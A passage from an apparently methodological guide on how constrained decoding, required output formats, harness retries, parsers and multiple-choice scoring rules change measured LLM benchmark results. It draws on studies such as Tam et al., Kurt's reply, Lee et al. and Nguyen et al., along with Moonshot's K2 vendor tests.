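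The report's appendix on evaluation details gives K2 an average of 66.1 on τ2-Bench, a test of multi-turn tool use, against 48.8 for DeepSeek-V3. The appendix specifies a temperature of zero (greedy decoding) and deterministic tools but does not mention the enforcer, so a reader can't tell from it whether the enforcer contributed to the gap.

Anyone can download K2's weights, so other companies serve it without Moonshot AI's software. After complaints about unreliable tool calls, Moonshot sent the same 4,000 requests to many hosts and published the results in its *K2 Vendor Verifier*. The table shows some of the November 2025 figures for K2-0905. A call passes if its arguments satisfy the schema.

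| Host or engine | Tool calls returned | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 1,274 | 100% |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 1,453 | 100% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 1,042 | 100% |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 1,007 | 76% |
| SGLang | 1,269 | 928 | 73% |
| Together | 1,266 | 911 | 72% |

A 24-point difference per call could decide the outcome of a long task. If errors were independent and each one ended the run, 94% of ten-call runs on vLLM would fail for this reason alone. Clustered errors and retries would make the actual loss smaller.

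The gap had other causes besides the missing enforcer. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recounts an engineer's attempt to match Moonshot's results. At first, K2 on vLLM returned only 248 tool calls, of which 218 passed. vLLM was silently dropping a setting that tells the model to begin its reply and turning empty messages into stray text in the prompt. Its parser also discarded usable calls because of their labels. Labels were supposed to look like `functions.search:2`, and the parser crashed when K2 wrote `search:2`. Moonshot's service avoids that problem by rewriting the labels in earlier messages before the model reads them, which users can't see.

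After the repairs, the number of successful calls rose more than fourfold, to 1,007. The share of calls that failed the schema check also rose, from 12% to 24%, because the model was attempting far more calls. A lower pass rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the system got worse.

In the remaining failures, the engineer found that K2 had called tools that were not in the current request, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. The engineer attributed the difference from Moonshot's service to vLLM's lack of an enforcer at the time. Moonshot also advises other hosts to add constrained decoding. The explanation is plausible, but neither account tests it directly by running one host with the enforcer on and then off.

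A perfect pass rate may also hide the model's mistake. If K2 opens a tool call and is about to name the missing image generator, the enforcer blocks that name, and K2 has to choose one of the available tools instead. The call then satisfies the schema but may do nothing useful. An unconstrained host logs the same mistake as an error.

### The harness

The harness determines what counts as the model's answer, so it can impose constraints even when decoding is unconstrained. Its answer-extraction code may accept only a number after the words "Final answer", or it may search the whole reply for anything that looks like a number. The lenient version recovers some answers that a token mask would otherwise have rescued, so adding the mask improves the score less. In some multiple-choice tests, the harness compares the model's probabilities for the listed options instead of having it write an answer,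 so an invalid answer is impossible.

Stop rules end generation when a certain string appears. A rule that stops at the first line break can remove rambling that follows a correct answer. It can also cut off a model that writes a line of reasoning before its answer.

Retries are often enabled by default and easy to overlook. Moonshot's verification script, for instance, repeats a failed request up to three times unless the user changes the number. An evaluator should search the code for retry counts, functions that repair broken JSON, and error handlers that drop questions from the results. The evaluator can also save every raw output and compare the number of outputs with the number of scored answers. If there are more outputs than answers, the harness has been retrying requests or discarding outputs.

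### The task environment

Many agent tasks list the available actions in the prompt at each turn. If the harness also copies that list into a tool's schema as a field's permitted values, and strict mode is on, the list becomes a legality mask. OpenAI encourages developers to design schemas that "make invalid states unrepresentable". This is sound engineering for a product, but in a test it means the schema handles part of the task that the model would otherwise have to do.

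Error messages also guide the model. The message "no such file" shows only that the model was wrong, while "no such file; did you mean `config.yaml`?" gives it the answer. Unlike a mask, an error message normally appears in the transcript, so a reviewer can see how much help the model got.

Some environments replace an illegal action without reporting it. They may skip the turn, move an out-of-range number to the nearest legal value, or pick a legal action at random. The transcript may then show only what the environment carried out. A reviewer can detect the substitution by comparing the model's raw output with the action log.

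### Testing from outside

Someone without access to the server or the code can still learn something from the system's behaviour.

**An invalid-output rate of zero** suggests that the format is being enforced, especially over many varied requests. Zero failures in 1,274 calls puts the true failure rate below about 0.24% with 95% confidence. But a model may also reach zero because it is good at the format. Ray asked Qwen2.5-1.5B for calendar entries in JSON, using only a prompt, and all 200 were valid. A zero rate is stronger evidence of enforcement if the unconstrained model is known to break the schema often, as K2 did on several hosts.

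Groq may have reached zero in another way. In a forum thread, *Moonshotai/kimi-k2-instruct-0905 errors with tool calls*, a Groq employee explained that its service returns an error when the model attempts a tool call and fails, so that the user's software can retry. Constrained decoding was still in development. Groq returned about 230 fewer tool calls than Moonshot in the November test, as we would expect if failed calls were not counted. The thread may describe a different version of the service from the one tested, so this explanation is uncertain.

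An evaluation may use a token mask even if some of its outputs are invalid. Refusals and length limits can produce invalid outputs, and Anthropic does not guarantee that outputs will match the capitalisation of values listed in the schema. For example, Claude may return "Conversation Topic 3" when the schema permits only "Conversation topic 3".

**A schema that conflicts with the prompt** is a more direct test. For example, the prompt might ask for the single word "banana" while the schema permits only a whole number. If the system returns a number every time, something is probably enforcing the schema. Classmethod's *I tried two patterns of Structured outputs with the Claude API* describes a milder conflict. The prompt asked Claude to include a confidence value with its verdict on a spam message, but the schema had no field for one, and Claude left it out.

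A model might have followed the schema even without a mask, especially because Anthropic adds a description of the format to the prompt when a developer requests JSON output. The tester therefore needs a control run that describes the schema in the prompt without enforcing it. If the control produces "banana" and the test produces numbers, the model's tendency to follow the schema can't explain the difference.

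The conflict can also help distinguish a mask from a retry loop. If the model almost never writes a number in response to this prompt, a retry loop will run for a long time or end in an error, while a mask will return a number on the first attempt. Endless whitespace is another sign of a mask. OpenAI warns that JSON mode can produce it when the prompt doesn't ask for JSON, presumably because the model is likely to write prose and whitespace is one of the few things the mask permits. The conflict test applies only to the system as it runs today, and an old score may come from different settings.

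Running the same weights on two hosts can reveal enforcement that neither host has announced. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* automates this for K2 by replaying Moonshot's prompts on another host and comparing the tool calls with Moonshot's own. Some differences are random. When Moonshot ran K2-0905 repeatedly on its own service, the runs agreed on when to call a tool with an average F1 score of only 84%, so Moonshot treats anything above 80% as normal. (F1 combines the share of a run's calls that match the reference with the share of reference calls that the run reproduced.) Groq scored 69.5%, so its service differed from Moonshot's in more than its handling of invalid calls.

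Scores can differ between hosts for reasons other than a mask. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that the company traced many odd benchmark scores to incorrect sampling settings, and that it now locks the sampling settings on its own service when the model is in thinking mode. Prompt templates, parsers and compressed copies of the weights can also produce gaps. To attribute a gap to a mask, an evaluator needs control of at least one host, where they can switch the mask off without changing anything else.

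## Measuring the effect of a required output format

An evaluator who can switch a mask on and off can measure its effect by comparing two runs that differ only in the mask. They can measure the effect of asking for a format by adding a third run whose prompt doesn't mention one.

| Run | Prompt | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | The task only | Off |
| Requested format | The task and a description of the format | Off |
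| Enforced format | Same as for the requested format | On |

Suppose a model scores 80% in free text, 72% when the prompt asks for JSON, and 75% when a mask also enforces it. Asking for JSON lowered the score by 8 points, and adding the mask raised it by 3. An evaluator who skipped the prompt-only JSON run would conclude that constrained decoding had lowered the score by 5 points.

Both formatted runs need a prompt that describes the format. Schall and de Melo (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, enforced a JSON schema on eleven small open models that answered questions about a passage of text. With a prompt written for JSON, the base version of Mistral-7B, which has had no training in following instructions, answered 71.5% of the questions correctly. With the same mask and a prompt written for free text, it answered 4.6% correctly. The same change of prompt lowered the instruction-tuned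 version's score by only about 3 points. Enforcing a format that the prompt doesn't describe can therefore produce a very low score that a one-line change to the prompt would have prevented.

### Separating the request from the mask

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) is the largest comparison of this kind. It separately varied whether the prompt contained the output grammar, whether the prompt contained two worked examples, and whether a mask enforced the grammar. Every formatted prompt had the grammar, the examples or both, and the baseline was free text.

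Lee and colleagues tested six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters (Qwen3-8B and 32B, OLMo3-7B, OLMo3.1-32B, SmolLM3-3B and Nemotron3-nano) and four models available only through a company's interface (GPT-5-nano, GPT-5.4-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast). The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, each with a place for reasoning before the answer. The models worked on competition math problems from MATH-500, graduate-level science questions from GPQA, ZebraLogic puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to match attributes, and a set of writing tasks. On the three reasoning tasks, the researchers gave credit for a correct answer even if the output broke the format.

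The format had a statistically significant effect in 39 of the 72 combinations of the six open models, three reasoning tasks and four formats. In 36 of those 39, the effect appeared with only a prompt instruction to use the format, without a mask. In the other 3, it appeared only with the mask. On average, the instruction lowered scores by 3.9 points and the mask lowered them by another 1.6.

The mask still did some harm. It had a significant effect in 15 combinations, including those where the request also had one, while chance alone would produce only three or four in 72 tests at the 5% level. Some losses were also larger than the overall averages. On MATH-500, the six open models lost about 7 points on average when asked for JSON and about 11 when it was enforced.

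Some of the harm may come from grammars that accidentally restrict the reasoning. The XML grammar allowed no angle brackets inside the reasoning or the answer, so a model could not write `x < 3` while working on an inequality. Lee and colleagues did not test whether this mattered, but five of the six open models lost noticeably more on MATH-500 when the mask enforced XML than when they were only prompted to use it.

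Asking for a format seems to reduce accuracy by changing how much the model writes. Across roughly 110,000 pairs of outputs, 71% of the formatted outputs were shorter than the free-text answer to the same question. Right answers turned wrong most often where the format had shortened or lengthened the output the most, and at those extremes more than 40% of right answers became wrong. Part of that 40% is noise, because the open models ran with sampling and answered each question once. The pattern was nearly the same whether or not a mask enforced the format.

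The writing tasks had no right answers, so Lee and colleagues used another model as a judge. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 51.5 to 37.8 when it had to write in LaTeX. To test whether the markup itself had lowered the score, they removed it and had the judge score the plain text. The drop shrank from 13.7 points to 10.1, so worse writing accounted for most of it.

### Closed models

The newer closed models mostly did not show these losses. With a format request but no mask, Claude Haiku 4.5 gained an average of 1.2 points across the three reasoning tasks, and Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano each gained 2.5. The older GPT-5-nano lost 5.2.

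The gains came largely from the logic puzzles, where GPT-5.4-nano improved by 13.5 points when asked for JSON. For each of two models, Lee and colleagues read 100 cases in which only the formatted answer was right. Most of the free-text failures were reasoning errors rather than scoring mistakes. A template with a field for reasoning apparently led the models to work through the clues more carefully.

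GPT-5.4-nano had the largest loss in the study by Lee and colleagues. It scored 88.9% on MATH-500 in free text. Its score fell by 2.7 points when the prompt asked for XML and by 59.4 points when a mask enforced XML. Under the mask, the model stopped doing the calculations and filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Enforcing JSON did not lower its score, and the older GPT-5-nano scored 86.7% with the same prompt and XML grammar. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained GPT-5.4-nano for structured output mainly in JSON. An evaluator who tested only GPT-5-nano, or only JSON, would have seen no sign of the loss.

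Four small models from three companies are too few to show that closed models in general avoid format losses. Anyone testing GPT-6 Astra or another current model needs to run the comparison on that model, in the format the test will use.

### The dispute over the first large losses

The debate began with Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, who reported that format restrictions severely damage reasoning. They compared free text with JSON requested in the prompt and with JSON mode. These are some of their scores, in per cent:

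| Model and task | Free text | JSON requested | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, GSM8K | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, GSM8K | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, last letters | 56.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, last letters | 70.1 | 28.0 | 7.6 |

Tam and colleagues found that one cause of the lower scores was the order of the reply. In the last-letter puzzle, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning in every JSON-mode reply, so it had to answer without working anything out. They also argued that parsing failures were not the main problem. This is true of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which lost 27 points on GSM8K when asked for JSON although only about 0.1% of its replies failed to parse, but not of Claude 3 Haiku, whose score fell from 86.5% to 23.4% when 60% of its JSON replies failed to parse.

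The reply, Kurt's *Say What You Mean*, came from dottxt, which sells constrained decoding under the name "structured generation" and so had a commercial interest in the outcome. Kurt objected that the compared runs used different prompts. The free-text prompt specified exactly how LLaMA-3-8B should lay out its answer. A JSON-mode prompt for the same puzzle gave only the instruction "You must use the tool", without describing a tool, mentioning JSON or naming any fields.

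Kurt also questioned the parsing. Tam and colleagues had used Claude 3 Haiku to extract the final answers from the free text. Kurt scored one set of their recorded LLaMA-3-8B outputs with three parsers.

| Parser | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One strict pattern | 0.35 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.57 |
| Several looser patterns | 0.61 |

The strict pattern rejected replies such as "The answer is AAA R", which the other two parsers interpreted as AAAR. The choice of parser changed the score by 26 points, more than many of the disputed format effects. Tam and colleagues had found a similar effect on GSM8K, where GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 43.7% with a strict pattern and 75.5% when a model parsed its answers.

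Kurt then wrote a prompt that described the JSON fields, with the reasoning first, and ran the last-letter puzzle with and without a mask. Accuracy was 0.73 without the mask and 0.77 with it. The comparison is properly matched, but the difference is about six questions out of 150, and the mask constrained more than the format because it also required a four-letter answer. Kurt showed that the early losses came largely from unequal prompts and parsers. But tests of one model on three short tasks could not show that formats are harmless in general, and later results from Lee and colleagues indicate that they are harmful for many open models.

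### Recovered formatting

Nguyen and colleagues designed their experiments around Kurt's objection. They gave each model the same prompt with the mask off and on, and repeated this for three ways of arranging the reasoning and the answer:

- The model writes one JSON object with a `reason` field and an `answer` field, and the mask covers all of it.
- The model reasons in free text and then writes a short JSON answer, and the mask covers only the answer.
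- The model reasons in free text, and a separate model, Qwen3-32B, converts the result to JSON under the mask.

The experiment covered ten open models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters. The table gives their GSM8K results with output as a single JSON object. The mask combined a format constraint with a validity constraint that required a whole number.

| Model | Outputs that parsed without the mask | Score without the mask | Score with the mask |
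|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 0.2% | 0% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.5% | 17.6% | 63.4% |
| Llama3-8B | 58.7% | 42.1% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 56.7% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.7% | 85.3% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.2% | 91.2% | 91.9% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.4% | 76.7% | 77.1% |

Gemma2-9B could already solve more than four-fifths of the problems without a mask, but the strict scorer was rejecting its answers because of their format. When the model reasoned in free text and then wrote a short JSON answer, it scored 82.9% without a mask. Tam and colleagues had also tested it on GSM8K with JSON requested in the prompt, and it scored 84.2% with their more forgiving parser. At most a few of the 86.7 points can therefore reflect anything other than recovered formatting.

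Nguyen and colleagues examined the rejected JSON outputs and found that many were usable. Some models wrote their reasoning as ordinary text before the JSON, and others put correct JSON inside a code fence. The rest of the table fits this explanation, since the models that already produced readable JSON gained little.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested the format constraint alone on the last-letter puzzle. Qwen3.5-9B rose from 23.1% to 86.7%, close to the 87.6% it reached without a mask after free reasoning. Qwen3-8B stayed at 75.6%. Llama3-8B rose only from 0% to 1.8%, although it scored 53.6% when it could reason in free text first. The mask made Llama3-8B's JSON readable, but almost all its answers were still wrong. The problem for this model was reasoning inside a JSON field, as Lee and colleagues would predict.

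### Strict and lenient scoring

Lee and colleagues found that a mask slightly lowers accuracy on average, while Nguyen and colleagues found that a mask almost always raises accuracy. Most of the disagreement comes from how they scored invalid outputs. When an output failed to parse, Lee and colleagues searched it for the answer anyway, while Nguyen and colleagues marked it wrong.

In Lee and colleagues' averages for the open models, the mask raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, while lenient accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. A strict scorer would count only the right answers in valid outputs. By a rough calculation that assumes valid and invalid outputs were equally accurate, strict accuracy would have risen from about 32% to about 51%. The same outputs would then show a loss of about 2 points under lenient scoring and a gain of about 19 under strict scoring.

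The two groups also masked different parts of the output. In Lee and colleagues' one-pass runs, the grammar covered the reasoning as well as the answer, so the mask could disturb both. Nguyen and colleagues applied the grammar only to the answer in two of their three arrangements, which is the case their theorem describes. Both groups agree that asking a model to reason inside a structured format often lowers accuracy, and that this request affects accuracy more than the mask does.

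Ray had three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters each answer 1,000 short problems, once with JSON requested in the prompt and once with a schema that allowed only an answer. Ray then scored the same runs leniently, giving credit for right answers in broken JSON, and strictly, giving none. The schema lowered lenient accuracy from 19.7% to 11.0% and strict accuracy from 12.0% to 11.0%. On the two-step arithmetic problems, it lowered lenient accuracy from 32.2% to 5.3% but raised strict accuracy from 3.3% to 5.3%.

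Ray also counted answers that were valid but wrong. The schema raised their share from 49.5% to 88.9%. Unlike broken JSON, these answers give a reviewer no sign of an error.

One of Ray's results is hard to attribute to the mask. In the calendar test, all of Qwen2.5-1.5B's unmasked entries were valid and 91.5% were correct. With the schema enforced, only 48.0% were correct, and nearly all the failures had a wrong meeting length, such as 180 minutes instead of 30. If every unmasked output already follows a rule, a mask that enforces exactly that rule changes nothing. Either the runs differed in some other way, or the grammar was narrower than the validator that checked the entries. Some engines fix the field order and spacing, for example, which a JSON validator ignores. An evaluator should therefore measure the invalid-output rate with the engine's own grammar, not with a general JSON validator.

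*LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!* (Long, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses one metric for performance when the output follows the required format and another for performance regardless of format. An evaluator who saves the raw outputs can calculate both without running the model again.

A report should lead with the lenient score if its claim is about what the model knows or can work out, and with the strict score if its claim is about whether the model can run unattended inside a particular piece of software. Tests of dangerous knowledge usually call for the lenient score, because a person can read an answer even when it is inside a code fence.

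### Room to reason

Some losses remain even when the prompts and scoring match. To find a cause, Schall and de Melo examined questions that a model answered correctly in free text but incorrectly under a JSON mask. The model gave the first token of its answer a lower probability under the mask. They conclude that the mask blocks the phrasing a model would be most likely to use, such as an introductory sentence, and pushes it into less probable wording.

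The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The analysis covered only questions where the masked run failed, and models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, with or without a mask. A fairer test would include questions that only the masked run got right. The scorer also accepted any free-text reply that contained the right phrase, which favours long replies over a short JSON field.

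Lack of room for intermediate steps is a better-supported cause, and a `reason` field placed before the answer provides that room. For example, if the task is to join the last letters of "Britt Tamara Elvis Nayeli", the model can use the field to write that the names end in t, a, s and i, then copy those letters into the answer. When the answer field comes first, the model has to produce "tasi" before it can write any of those steps.

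In a small follow-up study, Ray compared a schema that asked for only an answer with one that asked for a short rationale and an answer. Across four small models, accuracy was 26.8% without the rationale and 36.5% with it. Accuracy was 40.7% when the models solved the problem first and formatted the answer afterwards.

A reason field doesn't always help. When Schall and de Melo added a `thinking` field before the answer, the scores of all eleven models fell, with Phi-3 dropping from 63.2% to 36.8%. The task was to find a phrase in a passage, which takes little reasoning. They capped answers on this task at 64 tokens, and if the cap still applied with the added field, some models may have used up their tokens before reaching the answer. An evaluator who adds a reason field should raise the output limit and count how many outputs still reach it.

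Nguyen and colleagues tested a forced opening, "Let's think step by step", which earlier research had found helpful in prompts. The results were mixed. On GSM8K, the two smallest models gained about 2 points each, and the other five changed by less than 1. On AIME 2026, three models gained between 1 and 2.5 points, but Qwen3.5-4B fell from 62.2% to 55.6%. That drop amounts to two problems, since AIME 2026 has only 30, and scores varied by several points between runs. These results give no reason to expect a fixed opening to help a given model.

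### Choosing the rules of the comparison

The evaluator should choose the scoring rule before looking at any results, then check that it is equally accurate for every format. Lee and colleagues first scored MATH-500 with a program that extracted and compared the answers. Measured against a model acting as judge, the program wrongly failed about 3% of free-text answers and more than 10% of Markdown ones, so scoring errors explained part of the apparent loss from Markdown. When they switched to the judge, the average loss on MATH-500 shrank from 10.1 points to 6.6. Reading a few dozen rejected answers in each format usually reveals this kind of bias.

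The evaluator should test several prompt wordings, each with the mask off and on, and report the spread as well as the average. Using one identical prompt in both runs is not enough, because the mask's measured effect can depend on the wording. Nguyen and colleagues worded the GSM8K task in three ways, and Qwen3-8B's JSON score varied between wordings with a standard deviation of 22 points without the mask and 0.4 with it. Testing only one wording could have made the mask look nearly useless or enormously helpful.

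The significance test should compare the runs question by question. Lee and colleagues used McNemar's test, which looks only at the questions that one run got right and the other got wrong. If the mask had no effect, either run would be equally likely to be the correct one on each of these questions. Whether Kurt's gain of about six questions is significant depends on how many answers the mask corrected and how many it spoiled. If it corrected six and spoiled none, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time, compared with 31% if it corrected 15 and spoiled nine. Kurt reports only the totals, which are consistent with either case.

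To measure how well a model can reason, an evaluation should let it reason before it formats its answer. Lee and colleagues tried two ways of doing this with the open models. In the first, the model answered in free text and then reformatted its answer in a second turn. Compared with one-pass formatting, this significantly improved results on 42 of the 72 combinations and worsened them on 2. In the second, the model used its built-in thinking mode before writing the formatted answer, which improved results on 43 and worsened them on 11.

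A second turn can also give the model help that the free-text run lacked. On the science questions, Qwen3-8B scored about 7 points higher after reformatting than it had in free text, so the extra turn did more than change the format. The risk is greater if a stronger model does the formatting. Nguyen and colleagues had Qwen3-32B format the answers of models as small as Qwen3-1.7B. On the last-letter puzzle without a mask, Qwen3-1.7B scored 54.2% when it wrote its own JSON and 67.3% when the larger model wrote it. The larger model may have recovered answers that were badly written, or it may have solved some of the puzzles itself. The evaluator can find out by counting how many formatted answers differ from the conclusion of the original reasoning.

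## Measuring the effect of limits on what the answer can be

A schema that lists the options or fixes the answer's length, range or type carries information about the answer, so the score can rise because the mask rules out some wrong answers. An evaluator who attributes that gain to better formatting will overstate what the model did by itself.

How much a limit helps depends on how often the model would otherwise have broken it. Requiring four letters still allows 456,976 strings, but it can help because it rules out answers of three or five letters, which models do write. A much tighter limit can have little effect if models already follow it. When Nguyen and colleagues restricted film-review verdicts to "Positive" or "Negative", the accuracy of four Qwen models changed by at most 0.2 points, presumably because the prompt had already asked for one of those words and the models were giving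 one.

### Separating the format from the limit

Nguyen and colleagues used the same prompt to run the last-letter puzzle with the format constraint alone and then with the length limit added. They also ran a longer version with eight names and an eight-letter limit. The table shows percentage accuracy when the model reasoned in free text and then wrote a short JSON answer.

| Model | Names | No mask | Any string | Exact length |
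|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 4 | 53.6 | 53.6 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | 93.9 | 94.7 | 95.7 |
| Llama3-8B | 8 | 15.5 | 15.5 | 28.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8 | 65.7 | 65.7 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 83.9 |

Llama3-8B already wrote readable JSON, so enforcing the format added nothing, while the length limit added 17.4 points. For Qwen3.5-27B, the length limit added 1 point with four names and 3.9 points with eight, removing about a fifth of the model's remaining errors in both cases. The gain is smaller for a stronger model because it makes fewer errors for the limit to remove, but it grows again when the task is harder.

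In one of the paper's examples, the model correctly lists the last letters of Camilo, Becky, Eliza and Rebecca as o, y, a and a, then answers "oya". With the mask, it can't close the quotation marks after three letters, so it has to add a fourth. Another "a" is the likely choice because "o, y, a, a" appears just above. Nguyen and colleagues explain the correction this way, but the log they print shows "oya" for the constrained run too. This is probably a misprint, since a working four-letter mask would have blocked that answer. A second log does show a correction, from "aaday" without the mask to "aady" with it, for the names Selina, Tasha, Jarrod and Maddy.

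The mask cannot identify which letter is surplus. If the model had written "aada", the mask would have allowed only the closing quotation mark, and the answer would have been wrong.

Some of the gain comes from formatting rather than length. In a third log, the model outputs "H E N E" without the mask and "hene" with it, and a lenient scorer would have accepted both. Nguyen and colleagues do not report how many of the 17.4 points came from stray spaces. An evaluator could measure this by adding a run in which the mask allows any number of letters but no other characters. Any further gain from fixing the number of letters would then be due to the length limit.

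### A copying error or a missing check

In the "oya" example, the model may have solved the puzzle and slipped while copying out the answer, in which case the mask recovered an ability the model already had. Or the mask may have supplied a fact the model had failed to use, that four names must give four letters. The prompt did not state the length, and checking the length of an answer is part of doing the task carefully.

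For Llama3-8B, the evidence favours a copying error. When Qwen3-32B read Llama3-8B's free-text reasoning and wrote out the answer without a mask, it scored 68.7% with four names and 28.8% with eight. Llama3-8B scored about the same with the length limit (71.0% and 28.7%), which suggests that the correct letters were already in the reasoning. Qwen3-32B probably didn't solve the puzzles itself, because the much smaller Qwen3-8B scored 38.7% with eight names, and a larger model solving them from scratch should have done better than 28.8%.

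The length limit also had little effect when the reasoning was poor. When Llama3-8B had to reason inside a JSON field, adding the limit raised its four-name score by only 0.2 points, to 2.0%.

Still, a model that often writes "oya" after finding four letters can't do the task reliably by itself. The constrained score is the better estimate of how often Llama3-8B can find the letters, but the unconstrained score better predicts how often users without such a check will get a correct answer.

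A further control would separate the effect of stating the limit from the effect of enforcing it. The evaluator adds "The answer has four letters" to the prompt and runs the test with the mask off and on. If the unmasked score rises to the level of the masked one, stating the length was enough. If the unmasked score doesn't change, the model can't keep to the length even when the prompt states it, and the masked score is higher because the mask enforces the length.

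In the dispute over JSON mode, Kurt reported a four-point gain using a mask that also required four letters. Nguyen and colleagues found that the format alone added nothing after free reasoning on the same Llama model, so Kurt's gain may come partly or wholly from the length limit. Repeating Kurt's run with an unrestricted string as the answer would show how much of the gain comes from the limit.

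Field names also need to stay the same across these runs, because they can act as instructions. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* renamed the reasoning field from `steps` to a sentence telling the model to solve the problem step by step and show its reasoning. With nothing else changed, Qwen2.5-7B's score on GSM8K rose from 81.3% to 89.1%, and Llama-3.2-3B's fell from 60.5% to 48.5%.

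### Multiple-choice scoring

Evaluators limited answers long before they enforced JSON schemas. MMLU is a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects. Its original scoring program compares the model's probabilities for the letters A, B, C and D and picks the most probable, which gives the same result as greedy decoding under a mask that allows only those letters. Other programs ask the model to write the letter and then check what it wrote, without restricting its output.

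The difference attracted attention in 2023, when Meta's LLaMA scored much lower on a public ranking than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the scoring method by running three programs on the same questions. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Model | Model writes the letter | Program compares A to D | Program compares full answers |
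|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.7 | 63.6 | 48.8 |
| Falcon-40B | 57.1 | 55.8 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.1 | 47.0 | 37.7 |
| Falcon-7B | 27.8 | 25.4 | 35.0 |

For each of the eight models, the score from writing the letter was within 2.4 points of the score from comparing the probabilities of the four letters. Each prompt contained five worked examples, so the models presumably wrote a letter almost every time even when nothing restricted them to one. The large gaps came from the ranking's own program, which compared the probabilities of whole answers, such as "C. The second pharyngeal arch". Falcon-7B scored lower when the program considered only the four letters, which a mask alone can't cause. The programs also worded their prompts slightly differently.

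The restriction matters far more for chat models that see no worked examples. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, tested eight open models on the first token of the reply. Llama-3.1-8B scored 63.1% on MMLU when they compared only the option letters. It scored 6.4% when they considered every token in the vocabulary, because its most probable first token was a valid letter on only 9.5% of questions. The 6.4% badly understates the model's ability, because a fair unconstrained test would let it finish its reply, which might have ended in the right letter.

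The 63.1% was also too low. Cappelletti and colleagues started the reply with the words "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and compared the letters again. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose to 68.4%, and Gemma-2-9B's rose from 33.9% to 72.1%. Without those words, the program had compared the letters at a point where the model might not have been about to answer. Anyone who saw only the 33.9% would have concluded that Gemma-2-9B was mostly guessing.

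Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Scoring the Wrong Question* that this kind of scoring can fail completely. They gave models a multiple-choice question and asked how many of a hundred readers would answer it correctly, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the options. In one case, Qwen3-4B put nearly all its probability on "A", because it was about to answer the quoted question itself. The five permitted numbers together received about five trillionths of the probability, which the scoring program rescaled into a forecast as usual. Averaged over three Qwen3 models, the forecasts predicted the reader's success no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.49. (AUC is the probability that a success receives a higher forecast than a failure, so 0.5 is chance.) Starting the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the AUC to 0.62.

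Guo and colleagues recommend recording the option mass, the total probability of the options' first tokens before rescaling. For one-token options, this is the Z of the earlier formula. If the median option mass is below 0.5, the model would usually have written something else, and the evaluator should read some unrestricted replies to find out what. A score can still be useful when the option mass is low. In another of their tests, comparing "True" with "False" predicted well whether a model's trivia answers were correct (AUC 0.86), although the two words' combined median probability was below one in ten million. A high option mass can also mislead. When they put a space before each of five ratings, the option mass on Qwen3-4B rose to 0.99, but all five ratings now began with the same space token, so the first token couldn't distinguish between them.

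Both ways of scoring remain in use. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), comparing option probabilities is more common for models that have only been pretrained, and checking written answers is standard for fully trained ones. Some benchmarks use both. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) compares the probabilities of three options for open-weight models but has closed models write their answers, because their probabilities are not available. Only the closed models can therefore fail to choose one of the three options.

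That difference may be small for capable models. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) found that unscorable answers made little difference in most of its tests of GPT, Claude, Qwen and Llama models, though a few set-ups produced many of them. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) lets the model answer freely and has a separate model extract the chosen option. It reports the share of valid answers beside the accuracy, so readers can see how many answers were unscorable.

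### Guessing

Restricting the options also raises the score a model can get by guessing. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and writes "I'm not sure" for the rest, which the scorer marks wrong. A mask that allows only the N listed options turns each "I'm not sure" into a guess. If the guesses are random, the model's score rises from k to k + (1 − k)/N on average.

| Permitted answers | Score from guessing alone | Score if the model knows 40% |
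|---|---|---|
| Free text | about 0% | 40% |
| 0 to 999 | 0.1% | 40.1% |
| Four options | 25% | 55% |
| Three options | 33% | 60% |
| Two options | 50% | 70% |

The model can answer the same share of questions without guessing in every row. To compare tests with different numbers of options, an evaluator can subtract the guessing rate and rescale: (score − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N), where N is the number of options. For the four-option test, this gives (0.55 − 0.25)/0.75, or 40%. The correction applies only when the model always picks an option. If some of its answers were "I'm not sure", the correction would penalise it for guesses it never made.

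Real guessing rates can be higher than 1/N, because a model may eliminate options or spot patterns in how people write wrong ones. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) shows that models can often pick the right answer on popular benchmarks without seeing the question. An evaluator can measure this guessing rate by giving the model only the options.

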